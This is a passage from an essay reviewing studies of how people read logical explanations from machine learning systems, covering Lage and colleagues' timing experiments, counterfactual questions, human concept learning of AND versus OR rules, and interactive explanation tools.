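| Counterfactual instead of simulation | +8.6 to +21.0 | +13.7 to +19.9 |

The effect of repeating conditions was not statistically significant. None of the changes to the explanations had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy before speed, so people took longer.

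In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues also varied the number of ANDs and ORs. Longer outputs took more time, but it made no significant difference whether the extra length came from ANDs or ORs. This agrees with Booth and colleagues' result for DNF and CNF. (*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes the same pilots, so it doesn't count as further evidence.)

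The result for named concepts matters for nested formulas because printing a circuit as text requires either repeating each shared part wherever it occurs or giving it a name. Lage and colleagues expected names to help, but participants were about 8 to 13 seconds faster without them, possibly because they had to look up each name on another line. The number of edges in a circuit, which counts each shared part once, may therefore understate the work of reading it. However, each named concept appeared only twice in these explanations, so names might still help with parts that recur often.

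Participants took longer to answer counterfactual questions and got more of them wrong. Lage and colleagues suggest that people first worked out the original answer and then the new one. This difficulty is a problem for applicants, who often want to know what they would have to change. A list of necessary reasons answers that question more directly than a list of sufficient ones. The explanations in this experiment were all rules with conditions in DNF, so it would be worth testing whether people answer faster from a list of necessary reasons.

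### Learning a rule from examples

Psychologists have studied AND and OR for much longer, but mostly by asking people to work out a rule from examples. One of their oldest findings is that people learn "circle and blue" more easily than "circle or blue". *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) reports the same result from an online experiment with 1,596 participants and 108 concepts.

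They warn that such comparisons can mislead. Their objects had three shapes and three colours, so one in nine combinations is a blue circle, while five in nine are blue, circular or both. Someone who guesses at random, but says "yes" as often as the concept applies, gets about 80 percent right for "blue and a circle" and 51 percent for "blue or a circle". Positive examples of a rare concept may also be more informative.

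Feldman (2000) offers a similar explanation in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*. AND is true in one of four cases and OR in three, but they otherwise have the same structure. His participants generally did better when the smaller group of examples was labelled positive. The advantage of AND may therefore come from having fewer positive cases rather than from AND itself, so it isn't a good argument for presenting explanations as terms instead of clauses.

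Feldman's main finding was that people classify less accurately when the shortest formula for a concept has more literals. He showed people drawings of amoebas with three or four yes-or-no features, divided into examples and non-examples of a species, and then asked them to classify every amoeba from memory. Across 41 types of concept, the number of literals and which group served as the examples together explained about half of the variation in accuracy.

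His starting point was a 1961 study by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins of six types of concept with three features. People found type I easiest, then type II, then types III to V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI. Feldman's lengths fit this order exactly, but he calculated them with heuristics, and two of them are too high:

| Type | Concept | Feldman's length | Shortest length |
|---|---|---|---|
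| I | a is false | 1 | 1 |
| II | a and b are equal | 4 | 4 |
| III | if c then not b, else not a | 6 | 4 |
| IV | at least two features are false | 6 | 5 |
| V | a is true exactly when b and c both are | 6 | 6 |
| VI | an even number of features are true | 10 | 10 |

With the corrected lengths, type III ties with type II, although people find type III harder. The general trend still holds for these six types, but length doesn't predict the order of difficulty as precisely as Feldman thought.

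His shortest formulas can also be nested, so the result does not favor DNF. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) assumed in their model of concept learning that people build rules in DNF, but Piantadosi and colleagues point out that this is a hypothesis about the mind. In their own experiment, Piantadosi and colleagues found that participants behaved most like learners with a rich set of logical operations.

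One of their observations is relevant to conditions that allow several values, such as "low or medium GPA". People learned "blue or green" more easily than "circle or blue", and almost as easily as "circle and blue". An OR within one feature thus seems easier to learn than an OR across features. If this carries over to reading, Ji and Darwiche's general reasons may be easier to understand than their extra values suggest. But it may not carry over, because a formula that is hard to learn from examples may be easy to follow once it is written down.

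### Hundreds of reasons, and expert readers

The longest explanation in Lage and colleagues' experiments had ten lines. If each additional line also took one second, a list of 200 reasons would add more than three minutes to each question. Readers might give up long before that, as Booth and colleagues' pilot participants did, or they might learn to skim.

Showing only a few reasons also has a drawback. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and others, in which complete explanations were important for people to form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked.

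Experts may read differently from the students and online workers in these experiments. According to Booth and colleagues, a 2011 study by Huysmans and others with 51 non-experts in credit scoring found decision tables easiest to understand, whereas two studies of experts favoured decision trees over rules. The studies measured different things, so expertise may not explain the different results. An admissions officer knows which combinations of features are common and which rules look suspicious. Lage and colleagues designed the aliens in their experiments to exclude this kind of knowledge.

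Instead of reading a long list, people could ask the questions that interest them. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tests a system that lets users question an agent's behaviour in a logic-based language. Participants chose the right interpretation or query from four options significantly more often than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Many felt unsure after the lengthy instructions but said they understood the system quickly once they could try it. A similar tool could use Luna's complete reason to answer her questions, so she would not have to read the formula.
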